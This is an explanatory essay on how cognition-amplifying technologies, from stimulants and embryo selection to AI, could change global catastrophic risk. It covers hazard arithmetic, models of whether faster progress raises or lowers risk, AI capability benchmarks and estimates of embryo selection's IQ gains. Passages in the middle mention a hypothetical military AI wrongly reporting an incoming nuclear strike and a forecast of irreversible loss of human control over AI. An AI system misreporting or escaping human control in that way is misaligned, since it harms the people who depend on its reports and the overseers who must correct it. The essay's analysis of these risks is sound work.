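# How cognition-amplifying technologies could alter global catastrophic risk

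## What are cognition-amplifying technologies and global catastrophic risks?

Cognition-amplifying technologies are those that make people or groups think better or faster, or that do cognitive work in their place. They range from stimulant drugs to artificial intelligence (AI). A global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that does severe harm worldwide, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic far deadlier than COVID-19. These technologies matter to such risks because human decisions and inventions produce many of the risks and are the only defence against any of them. For example, a biologist who can design vaccines faster could shorten a pandemic, but she could also use much the same skills to help start one.

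### Three kinds of technology

Some cognition-amplifying technologies strengthen individual minds. Stimulants such as modafinil keep a tired person alert. Embryo selection lets parents who use in vitro fertilisation choose among embryos based on genetic predictions, in principle including predictions of intelligence. Brain–computer interfaces link a person's nervous system directly to a machine.

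Other technologies improve the judgement of groups, and can do so without making any member cleverer. Writing and the internet did this on a huge scale, and narrower inventions do it for a single purpose. In a prediction market, for instance, people bet on future events and the prices serve as a collective forecast.

AI can automate cognition, meaning that a machine does the cognitive work itself. Chess programs did this decades ago, but only for chess. Large language models, which learn to predict text by training on enormous amounts of it, now do it across many fields. Developers also build these models into agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out a task over many steps.

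The boundaries between these categories are loose, and a single AI system can belong to any of them. A chemist who asks a language model to explain a reaction is strengthening her own mind, while a laboratory that lets the same model plan and run experiments overnight has automated the work. In 2017, Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen made a related distinction between tools that provide an answer, such as calculators, and tools that change how their users think, such as spreadsheets. How fast a technology spreads matters as much for catastrophic risk as what it does. A child born after embryo selection needs at least two decades to become a working scientist, whereas a developer can run thousands of copies of a new AI model as soon as training ends.

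### From amplified people to ultraintelligent machines

The idea of amplifying intelligence dates from the early years of computing. In 1956, W. Ross Ashby, a British pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), argued that solving a problem is largely a matter of selecting the right option from a set. He reasoned that since machines can amplify the power to select, they should be able to amplify intellectual power much as engines amplify muscle. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the psychologist and computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider hoped that brains and computers, tightly coupled, would think in ways that no brain had alone.

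Douglas Engelbart turned this hope into a research programme. In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), he set out to help people such as diplomats, executives and scientists understand and solve complex problems. By the mid-1960s, his laboratory was using a system designed for this purpose every day. Engelbart also noticed a feedback loop in which people with better tools for handling information can build even better ones.

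The mathematician I. J. Good described a version of that loop in which machines do the improving. In a 1965 article he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He added the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

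Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, returned to human amplification in a 1993 essay on the technological singularity, his name for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes the future unpredictable. He thought amplification might be an easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than building AI from scratch, but not necessarily a safer one. Humans evolved to treat competition as deadly, and Vinge suspected that a newly designed mind might be more benign.

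### Putting a number on catastrophe

Definitions of global catastrophic risk differ in how severe an event must be. The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 covers events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), the government assessment that the act called for and the research organisation RAND produced, compares this definition with others. A paper for the United Nations disaster-reduction office sets the threshold at 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, which the influenza pandemic of 1918–1920 would meet. Another common threshold, the death of 10% of humanity, is far higher and would mean more than 800 million deaths today.

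Existential risk is narrower than global catastrophic risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it as the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The act counts only extinction. A worldwide totalitarian regime that nobody could ever overthrow would be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition, but not the act's, if the population survived.

To compare dangers over time, analysts use a hazard rate: the chance per year that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the rate *h* stays constant, the risk over a century is

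1 − (1 − *h*)¹⁰⁰

Willis and colleagues give an annual probability of 6.7 × 10⁻⁵ for a supereruption, the largest class of volcanic eruption, which is about 0.67%, or 1 in 150, over a century. A hazard rate of only 1% a year compounds to 63% over the same period.

Rates rarely stay constant when people are involved. A risk trajectory is the path of a hazard rate over time, as technology and safeguards change. Suppose, as an invented example, that a rate starts at 1% a year and halves every ten years. The century's risk then falls from 63% to about 18%, and more than half of what remains comes in the first decade. (Some risks attach to a single transition, such as the first arrival of superintelligent AI, and fit this arithmetic badly.)

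### A baseline from six hazards

The RAND team reviewed the literature on the six hazards named in the act. The table shows their findings on likelihood and the direction they expected each risk to move over the following decade.

| Hazard | Likelihood | Expected direction |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | About 30 m across: every 100 years or so. About 300 m: every 100,000 years. About 3,000 m, with global devastation: every 10 million years | Constant or falling |
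| Supervolcano | A supereruption roughly every 15,000 years | Constant or falling |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for the 21st century run from negligible to above 80% | Rising |
| Severe climate change | Less than 1% for warming above 4°C | Rising |
| Severe pandemic | Strong evidence that natural pandemics will increase; little evidence on laboratory accidents or engineered pathogens | Rising |
| AI | Deeply uncertain | Apparently rising, by an unknown amount |

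Natural hazards have return periods because geologists and astronomers can count ash layers and craters. On these figures, a supereruption is several hundred times as frequent as a globally devastating impact. Nothing comparable exists for nuclear war, and estimates of its probability range from negligible to above 80%. That range is too wide to treat as a margin of error, which helps explain why Willis and colleagues chose not to build their assessment around probabilities.

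The risks they expected to grow are those driven by human activity. They listed the pace and nature of new technology and the maturity of global governance among the causes of change. Cognition-amplifying technologies could alter both, so these technologies are much more relevant to these risks than to asteroids.

AI has its own row, but Willis and colleagues treated it mainly as an amplifier of the other dangers. In one of their scenarios, an AI system that supports military decisions wrongly reports an incoming nuclear strike, and a human leader orders retaliation. They also expected AI to help people detect and contain pandemics, asteroids and climate change. They listed human disempowerment, in which people lose control over their own future, as a possible outcome, but found inadequate evidence that AI's added effects would lead to global catastrophe within the period they studied. This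 finding is weaker than evidence of safety, and it rests on literature from 2024 and earlier.

### How far the automation of cognition has come

AI systems have changed a great deal since then. The best-known measure of the change is the 50% time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). It is the length of task, measured by how long the task takes a human, that an AI system completes in 50% of attempts.

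METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks, which are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of their successful attempts. An AI agent then tries each task several times. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time, and the horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the human times are closer to those of a new hire or a freelancer than to those of an employee who already knows the project.

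In its January 2026 revision, METR (2026) put OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 3.5 minutes and GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 214 minutes, a sixtyfold rise in under two and a half years. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in the spring of 2026. METR marks every value above 16 hours as unreliable with that set of tasks, because when a model succeeds at nearly everything it attempts, the data no longer show where it would start to fail.

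Individual time horizon estimates are uncertain even below the ceiling. METR's tracker page also cites about 137 minutes for GPT-5, well short of the 214 minutes in the January revision. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, found that a systematic error the size of the usual spread between human testers would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. Equal multiples of the time horizon also don't always represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons for 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, and part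 of the increase from GPT-4 to GPT-5 fell within that easier range.

METR has since extended the test to longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 20 November 2026). According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but the models are weaker at work that calls for judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

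Real workplaces show a similar gap. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents' success rate on research tasks that take humans two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. The rate varied widely by task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models to users. On these figures, agents succeed half the time on tasks of a few hours at most, far below the 16 hours or more on METR's suite. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses company data of this kind to argue that the benchmark is misleading because tests that a computer can mark favour tidy tasks. The two sets of tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but his explanation fits METR's own November results.

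Even patchy automation may already be speeding up AI research. Evaluators spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They estimated that benchmark scores for the company's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. They credited AI with most of the acceleration, though human researchers remained in control. Employees with access to the most capable internal model believed that it made them about 12 times as productive, so either they overestimated its help or most of the productivity gain did not translate into faster model improvement. Outsiders cannot easily check these findings, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

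### Where cognition can act on a risk

Security analysts often treat a risk as the product of three factors. The threat is the chance that someone or something sets off a harmful event. Vulnerability is the chance that the event gets past society's defences. The consequences are the damage that follows. Because the factors multiply, a change in one can cancel a change in another. For example, if easier access to expertise doubles the threat of an engineered pandemic and faster detection halves society's vulnerability to it, the risk stays the same.

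Cognition can raise or lower each factor. More capable minds and machines put dangerous designs within reach of more people, but they could also help diplomats negotiate agreements that keep rivals from attacking. These capabilities can help operators find and repair weak points in a power grid, but if every operator comes to rely on the same faulty AI model, their grids will share a weakness. After a disaster, good planning gets food and medicine to survivors, but a misjudged response can turn a regional crisis into a global one.

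Willis and colleagues similarly sort countermeasures into four kinds: those that reduce the likelihood of the event, disrupt the mechanism that leads to harm, limit the severity, or improve response and recovery. In their example of a severe solar storm, nobody can stop the storm, but engineers can install controls that shut down the grid on warning, utilities can stockpile transformers, and governments can store food for the weeks without power.

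The available options depend on the hazard. The team found no credible way to prevent a supervolcanic eruption or disrupt its mechanism, so better thinking can help mainly with warnings, evacuation and feeding the survivors. They marked response and recovery as not applicable for AI because the possible pathways and outcomes were too uncertain to plan for, which leaves most of the work on AI to be done before anything goes wrong.

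## Does faster technological progress raise or lower total risk?

Every other technology depends on thinking, so technologies that make thinking better or cheaper are likely to speed up technological progress as a whole. Whether that makes a catastrophe more likely depends largely on the timing of each danger. Some dangers last as long as a certain condition does, and faster progress may end that condition sooner. Others come with a single change, and faster progress may leave people less prepared for it.

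### State risks, step risks and Bostrom's lever

In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks. A state risk grows with the time spent in a given condition. The EA Forum entry *State vs. step risk* gives the example of asteroids, since one of a given size is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk comes from a single transition and doesn't necessarily depend on how long that transition takes. Bostrom gave the example of a minefield, where running across twice as fast doesn't halve the danger.

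A single technology can bring both step risk and state risk. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, some physicists worried that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They thought the chance was exceptionally small, and the test went ahead, as Baum recounts in *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies* (2014). That step risk was over in seconds, but the nuclear arsenals that followed have posed a state risk ever since.

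Bostrom then asked readers to imagine a lever that speeds up civilisation's large-scale development, including its technology and economy, while daily life goes on at the usual pace. If development leads somewhere safer, pulling the lever reduces state risks because people spend fewer years exposed to them along the way. But civilisation must still go through every step, with less time to prepare.

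He thought the state risks of his own day were low. An existential catastrophe seemed very unlikely to him in a decade without technological progress, so a ten-year delay would add little risk and might allow useful preparation for superintelligence. On this view, the speed of progress matters mainly because it affects how ready people are when the dangerous transitions come.

*Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, reports an objection from Kenzi Amodei. Astronomers can detect about 10²² stars but have seen no civilisation spreading among them, so something must stop nearly every planet from producing one. If that obstacle lies in our future, it is probably not a runaway AI, since an AI that colonised space would be as visible as its builders would have been. Other dangers would then have to be larger than Bostrom supposed, which would strengthen the case for getting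 through them quickly. The argument is fragile because the obstacle may instead lie in our past. For example, the origin of life could be improbable enough to explain by itself why we see no other civilisations.

Slower progress doesn't necessarily improve preparation, either. Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, reconstructs an argument from the same chapter for starting AI research early. In this argument, society will prepare seriously only once a large research effort is under way. An effort that starts early has less technology to build on and takes longer to succeed, which leaves more time for serious preparation. Starting late and then rushing could be the worst schedule.

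### The arithmetic of speed

A simple formula combines the two kinds of risk. Let *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on be the hazard rates in each year until civilisation reaches a safe condition in year *T*, and let *q* be the step risk on the way there. Then

chance of survival = exp(−(*h*₁ + *h*₂ + … + *h*_T)) × (1 − *q*)

The exponential turns the sum of the yearly rates into the chance of getting through all the years. The formula leaves out any risk after year *T*, which is a large assumption.

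If state risks run at 0.2% a year, safety is 100 years away and the step risk is 5% (all invented figures), the chance of survival is exp(−0.2) × 0.95, or about 78%, so the total risk is about 22%. The table shows the effect of changing the timing.

| Case | Years to safety | Yearly hazard | Step risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100 | 0.2% | 5% | 22% |
| Five times as fast, nothing else changes | 20 | 0.2% | 5% | 9% |
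| Five times as fast, poorly prepared | 20 | 0.2% | 19% | 22% |
| Five times as fast, with a fivefold yearly hazard | 20 | 1% | 5% | 22% |
| Ten years' delay, better prepared | 110 | 0.2% | 3.1% | 22% |

Reaching safety in 20 years cuts the total risk to 9%, but the benefit disappears if haste raises the step risk to about 19%, or if developing technology five times as fast creates five times the hazard each year. A ten-year delay, with a risk of 0.2% a year, lowers the total risk only if the extra preparation brings the step risk down from 5% to below about 3.1%.

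The case for delay depends on how much protection the extra time provides. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) examines this for the last stretch of development before AI outperforms top human experts. The paper divides risk into state hazard, which accrues for every month a model is in use, and step hazard, which accrues for every unit of capability gained. Slowing development adds state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged. A pause stops step hazard while it lasts, but state hazard from models already in use continues to accrue. Either policy reduces total risk only if safety research makes enough progress in the meantime.

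Gan takes the starting figures from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed the stretch lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in an irreversible loss of human control. A regulator wants to cap the hazard at roughly 1% a month, but the final model's hazard without added safety research would be about 57 times the cap. To meet the cap, safety research must halve the hazard nearly six times. Even if the developer devotes all its computing power to this research, each halving takes 2.9 months at the assumed productivity, so the total is about 17 months.

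The regulator also refuses to delay any milestone by more than 12 months because it fears a rival will overtake. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, no policy can satisfy both limits. Under somewhat better conditions, a developer could do safety research first and then repeat the full-speed path, which would leave a catastrophe risk of about 8%. These percentages rest on forecasters' judgements, so they are poor evidence of how dangerous AI is. The dependence on research productivity is harder to avoid, and nobody has measured how much risk a given amount of safety research removes.

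### Will richer societies buy more safety?

The examples so far treat hazard rates as given, but people can spend money to lower them. In 2020, the economist Leopold Aschenbrenner built a model in which risk rises and then falls as a society grows richer. He concluded that faster growth could raise risk at first but still improve the odds of long-run survival. He added that a catastrophe might be impossible to avert if risk grew quickly with the size of the economy and returns to research fell fast.

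Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, reworked the model, beginning with a world that has no safety policy. The hazard rate δ depends only on the level of technology, *A*. To find the cumulative risk *X*, they add up the hazard at each level, multiplied by the time spent there:

*X* = ∫ δ(*A*) ÷ (d*A*/d*t*) d*A*

The chance of survival is exp(−*X*), where *X* is the hazard rate added up over all time. Doubling the pace of technological progress halves the time spent at each level of technology, and so halves *X*. If the hazard rate never falls towards zero, *X* is infinite and a catastrophe is certain at any pace. In this setting, faster progress either raises the chance of survival or leaves it unchanged. Stagnation makes a catastrophe certain in the long run, because the hazard rate stays at the same positive level forever.

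This holds only if everything that affects risk speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which protective policies improve as time passes, regardless of how fast technology advances. In that case, accelerating technology alone can reduce a positive chance of survival to zero. Bostrom's worry about preparation time is similar, because it involves AI development speeding up while work on treaties, institutions or safety research does not.

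Next they add a planner who chooses how much of society's potential consumption to give up for safety, whether by paying for pandemic detection or by banning risky products. If *x* is the share that people still consume, then

hazard rate = *k* × *A*ᵅ × *x*ᵝ

where *k* is a constant. Two assumptions do much of the work. Technology itself makes the world more dangerous (α is above zero), and society can always make itself safer without becoming poorer, by putting all its new wealth into protection (β is larger than α).

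While people are poor, extra consumption matters a great deal to them, so the planner gives up none of it for safety and the hazard rises. Once they are rich, extra consumption adds little and they have more to lose, so the planner spends more and more on safety and the hazard falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar curve economists have drawn for pollution.

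In the model, long-run survival is possible only if the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough as consumption rises. Otherwise, spending on safety grows too slowly. Economists describe how quickly this value falls with a number, γ. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. Survival requires γ to be above 1, which means that each doubling adds less than the one before and wellbeing approaches a ceiling.

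Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation sets γ at 1.5, a common estimate, and today's hazard at about 0.1% a year. They chose the other values so that the hazard would peak around 2049. The chance of surviving forever from today is then about 65%. Jumping ten years ahead in technology raises that chance by only 0.7 percentage points, and an added one-time risk of about 1.1% from the jump would cancel the gain. So even under assumptions that favour speed, a modest loss of preparation could outweigh the benefit of saving a decade.

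They also consider danger from developing technology itself. The yearly hazard then depends on the pace of progress raised to a power, ζ. If ζ is 1, moving twice as fast doubles the hazard and halves the time, so total risk stays the same, as in the fivefold-hazard case in the table. Speed raises total risk if ζ is above 1 and lowers it if ζ is below 1. With a good planner, speed lowers total risk over a wider range of ζ, because faster progress prompts more precaution. The size of this effect depends on whether one safety measure can cover many experiments. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases can, but protective equipment has to go into every laboratory.

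In the next version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) look for the growth rate that minimises risk and find that it is typically positive and may easily be high. Raising growth towards that rate requires no trade-off between prosperity and safety, but raising it further does, so the result doesn't justify acceleration in general.

### When the planner fails

Some evidence fits the idea that rich societies spend money on safety. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests that the sharp rise in research spending on alternative energy may be one example. But climate change gave people decades of visible warning. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes a worse sequence for AI, in which developers fix the goals of a powerful system before anyone realises that growth is raising the risk. By then, it would be too late to spend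 that wealth on precautions.

In the 2019 forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Carl Shulman objected that fear of conquest can drive a country to build dangerous weapons however rich it becomes. He saw the main problem as coordination, which extra consumption does not solve. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a sufficiently severe and lasting policy failure would overturn their conclusion. They also cite work by Shulman and Elliott Thornley arguing that present policy is far from optimal, even by the standards of people who care little about the distant future.

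*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and divide their effort between speed and safety. In the model, giving each company more resources always brings the expected arrival of AGI forward, but it can raise or lower the risk, depending on which side of a cutoff the companies are on. A regulator who looks only at arrival dates could therefore misjudge the danger.

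In another forum discussion, *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, one participant argued that the case for acceleration probably fails when the coming peak in risk is very high, as it might be with AGI. A high peak alone doesn't show this. If people must pass through the peak anyway, and hazard depends only on the level of technology, passing through it faster still means less exposure. The argument does hold if people can use the time before the peak to lower it, for example by speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones.

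### How much risk is extra growth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) asks how much risk of extinction people should accept if AI offers rapid growth. He supposes that using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a constant yearly chance of ending humanity.

He measures both the extinction risk and the economic gain in terms of consumption. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times average yearly consumption. If the yearly extinction risk is 1%, running the AI for another year loses the equivalent of 1% of six years' consumption, or 6% of one year's, and brings a 10% gain, so it is worth continuing. People value life more highly as they grow richer, and they should stop running the AI once a year of life is worth ten times yearly consumption. When that happens depends on γ, the same measure of how quickly extra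 consumption loses its value.

| γ | Best time to use the AI | Consumption at the end | Total extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

At a yearly risk of 2%, the cost of the first year is 12% of consumption, which exceeds the gain, so the best choice is to stop at once for every value of γ in the table. Jones says he made up the 1% and 2% figures. Both are well within the range of expert opinion, so plausible inputs to the model can make the best choice either four decades of AI or none.

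Even infinite consumption doesn't change the answer much when γ is 2 or more, because wellbeing has a ceiling. Longer lives change it much more, because if AI cures diseases, people can weigh the deaths it prevents directly against the deaths it might cause. Jones finds that large reductions in mortality can make large existential risks acceptable. *Superintelligence 27* notes a similar argument for speed, on behalf of people alive now who would otherwise die before the technology arrives. It adds that once these people have a fair chance of very long lives, they have more to lose from haste.

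A high γ makes Jones's planner stop AI early, but in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model it creates the safe future that makes speed attractive. The results differ because the models make different assumptions about what happens if people stop. Jones attaches the risk to using AI, so stopping is safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner start from a world that is already dangerous, where stopping leaves people exposed indefinitely. A decision about real AI has to compare the risk of going ahead with the other risks that AI might reduce.

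### Cheaper technology in more hands

Technology also spreads, which a model with a single planner leaves out. Shovelain and Turchin (2018), in *The Probability of a Global Catastrophe*, count the independent groups that can use a dangerous technology. If each of *n* groups has a chance *p* of causing a catastrophe in any year, then over *T* years

chance of catastrophe = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*nT*)

If 100 groups each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the cumulative risk reaches about 10% after a century and 95% after 3,000 years. But as equipment gets cheaper, more groups can afford it. When Shovelain and Turchin let the number of groups grow exponentially, the chance of catastrophe climbs from 1.4% in the tenth year to 98.7% in the twentieth, a period they call a "dangerous decade". In a version where each group's technology also becomes more dangerous over time,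 the climb takes only a couple of years.

These dates are unreliable. The paper is an unfinished draft, and the two men left queries in it about their own equations. They say that the number of groups doubles every two years, but on their curve it doubles about every 1.4 years. They also multiply the latest number of groups by all the years so far, which assumes that every group had the technology from the start. If both errors are corrected, the same rise takes about 16 years.

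Risk still follows the same general pattern after the correction. Making every group ten times less dangerous delays the rise in risk by only about seven years, because growth in the number of groups soon offsets the reduction. This matters because cognition-amplifying technology could increase the number of capable groups by making expertise easier to acquire.

In the model, defenders cannot improve and the groups act independently, so it shows the effect of spreading access when nothing counteracts it. Faster progress in such a world brings the disaster sooner without leading to a safer state. Shovelain and Turchin suggest halting progress, reducing the number of independent groups or restricting access through a global control system. They also note that a smaller catastrophe might stop technological growth before a larger one became possible.

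### Does a safe period ever come?

Bostrom's case for pulling the lever and the growth models both require risk to be very low in the future. Philosophers call the belief that humanity faces high risk now but will soon be much safer the "time of perils" hypothesis. Its best-known critic, Thorstad (2023), argues in *High risk, low reward* that across a range of assumptions, high existential risk makes efforts to reduce it less valuable, because a civilisation that survives this century may well perish in the next. He is challenging the view that these efforts have astronomical value because the risk is high.

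Surviving the present century opens up an immense future only if later risk falls very low. If the risk stays at 20% a century, humanity can expect four more centuries on average, and removing this century's risk entirely raises that to five. If it stays at 1% a century, the expectation rises from 99 to 100. The gain in both cases is one century, which is a great deal for the people who live in it but far from astronomical.

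For civilisation to survive in the long run, the risk of its ending must keep falling. Even a steady risk of 1% per century would end civilisation after about 10,000 years on average. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's terms, the hazard rate (the risk per unit of time) must fall quickly enough for its total over all future time to remain finite.

According to *Summary*, a digest of his paper, Thorstad regards the Kuznets curve as the best argument for a time of perils but doesn't think it succeeds. In Aschenbrenner's 2020 model, consumption drives the risk, so rich people can become safer by consuming a little less. Thorstad replies that technology plausibly drives the worst risks. Consuming less doesn't protect anyone from a cheap method of making pathogens once people know it.

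Trammell and Aschenbrenner think their newer model meets this criticism, and it partly does. Technology now raises the hazard directly, and the hazard still eventually falls. But it falls because they assume that society can always offset each new danger by spending the wealth that comes with it. If dangers outgrow the available protection, catastrophe is unavoidable in their model unless consumption falls towards zero. We can't settle from the historical record which assumption holds for technologies that don't exist yet.

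A technology may also replace one state risk with another if its protection needs constant upkeep. Particles injected into the upper atmosphere could cool the planet, but Baum points out that they would fall out within five to ten years. If a war or a pandemic stopped the injections, temperatures would rise rapidly when people were least able to cope.

Another reply is that a superintelligent system under human control might manage the remaining dangers so well that the hazard stayed near zero. This is a more direct route to a safe period than growing wealth, but it requires taking what may be the largest step risk of all. Anyone who expects AI to end the time of perils therefore has a stronger reason to care how well the transition to superintelligence goes than how soon it comes.

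Another reply needs no evidence of future safety. If a safe period never comes, a catastrophe eventually happens however fast technology advances. People who care only about permanent survival can therefore plan as though a safe period will come, since their choice matters only if it does. This reasoning is valid for them, but most people also care how long civilisation lasts. Suppose a world with frozen technology faces a 0.01% risk of catastrophe each year, and progress would permanently raise this to 0.1%. Neither world survives forever, but the frozen one lasts 10,000 years on average and the other only 1,000.

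## What would smarter humans do to catastrophic risk?

In the models so far, the pace of technology changes but the people who manage it are no smarter than before. Human enhancement would also make those people smarter. Philosophers debating whether this would make catastrophes less likely often have large improvements in mind, but today's methods offer small ones at best.

### How much embryo selection can add

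To compare the embryos from a cycle of in vitro fertilisation (IVF), a laboratory reads each one's DNA and calculates a polygenic score, which adds up the tiny effects of a great many genetic variants on a trait. If parents choose the embryo with the highest score for intelligence, the average gain over a random choice is

gain in IQ points = *E*(*n*) × 15 × √(*r*² ÷ 2)

*E*(*n*) is the expected maximum of *n* draws from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, which is 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten. The rest of the formula is the spread in predicted IQ among one couple's embryos. IQ has a standard deviation of 15, and *r*² is the share of the population's variance in IQ that the score explains through a person's own genes. The formula halves *r*² because the genetic variance among siblings is half that of the whole population.

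The gain from embryo selection grows slowly as the number of embryos increases. In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019) estimate that selecting from 1,000 embryos gains only about 1.7 times as much as selecting from ten. They used an approximation, and the exact values of *E*(*n*) give 2.1 times. A typical IVF cycle also yields only about five viable embryos, so most of the disagreement about embryo selection is about *r*².

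Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, assumed a spread of 7.5 IQ points among a couple's embryos, which requires a genetic score that explains half of the variation in IQ. Under that assumption, selecting the best of ten embryos would add 11.5 points. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis using data from 2016–17, put the upper limit at 9 points. Karavani and colleagues used an existing genetic score that explained about 4% of the variation, and simulated embryos by recombining the genomes of actual adults. They found a gain of about 3 points from selecting among ten embryos and 2.5 from selecting among five.

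Companies now claim more. Nucleus Genomics, a US start-up, offers parents predictions of their embryos' height, eye colour and intelligence, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing* (2026). In September 2026 the company advertised a gain of 14 IQ points, but that is the expected gap between the best and worst of ten embryos. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) reports that the company's own white paper puts the gain over an average embryo at about 7 points.

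| Estimate | Variation in IQ explained | Gain from the best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom | 50% (assumed) | 11.5 points |
| *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* | 33% (upper limit) | 9 points |
| Nucleus, as reported by Freedom Bunker | 19% | 7 points |
| *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* | 14% (upper limit) | 6 points |
| Karavani and colleagues | 4% | 3 points |

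The 14% in the table comes from a critical genetics newsletter, which took it from a large study of siblings and treated it as the most that any such score could explain. Nucleus claims 19%. Much of the difference may come from how the company adjusts for test error. It checked its score against a reasoning test that takes only a few minutes. Fawns-Ritchie and Deary (2020) found that people's results on this test on two occasions correlated at only about 0.6. If the tests behind the 14% were equally noisy, the limit for underlying ability would be about 23%, and 19% would be possible.

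The US advertising industry's watchdog found that Nucleus had failed to show that it could identify the embryo with the highest IQ, and Nucleus said it would appeal. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded in December 2025 that clinics should not yet use polygenic screening. Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby* points out that polygenic scores tend to work less well for people without European ancestry, because most of the research has studied Europeans.

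Even an accurate score leaves a lot to chance. Karavani and colleagues considered using a score that explains 15% of the variation in IQ to choose among ten embryos from average parents. They expected the resulting child to have an IQ of about 106, with a 95% range of 88 to 125 and a one-in-four chance of falling below the population average.

Much larger gains would require iterated embryo selection, in which a laboratory turns stem cells from the best embryo into eggs and sperm, uses them to make new embryos and selects again. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that ten rounds could raise IQ by as much as 130 points. Nobody can yet reliably make human eggs and sperm this way, and a genetic score developed on ordinary people might stop predicting intelligence long before the tenth round.

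All these gains would arrive slowly, since a child conceived in 2026 would not turn 25 until 2052 and would probably be much older before running a laboratory or a ministry. Shulman and Bostrom expected the effects over 50 years to be significant but probably not drastic. If AI transforms research before the middle of the century, children selected as embryos today will play almost no part in managing that change.

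### Stimulants and brain implants

Stimulants act within hours, but there is little evidence that they help healthy people solve hard problems. In *Not so smart?*, Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023) gave each of 40 adults methylphenidate (often sold as Ritalin), dextroamphetamine, modafinil and a placebo, in random order and at least a week apart. After each dose, participants worked on puzzles that required picking the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. Like planning a delivery route, these puzzles are hard because the number of possible combinations grows very quickly.

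The drugs made people try harder without making them more successful. On methylphenidate they spent almost as long on the easiest puzzles as they spent on the hardest with a placebo. They found the best solution about as often, in roughly half of attempts, but the average value of their choices fell slightly and each move achieved less. (Modafinil's effect on time was too small to rule out chance.)

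People who made better moves than average on the placebo tended to make worse moves than average on the drugs, and vice versa. Random noise would have scrambled the ranking rather than reversed it. Bowman and colleagues think the drugs made people less systematic, which hurt those who already had a good method. We can't infer much from the experiment about an exhausted official on the third night of a nuclear crisis, who may benefit simply from staying awake. But it gives no reason to expect that stimulants would make a rested official wiser.

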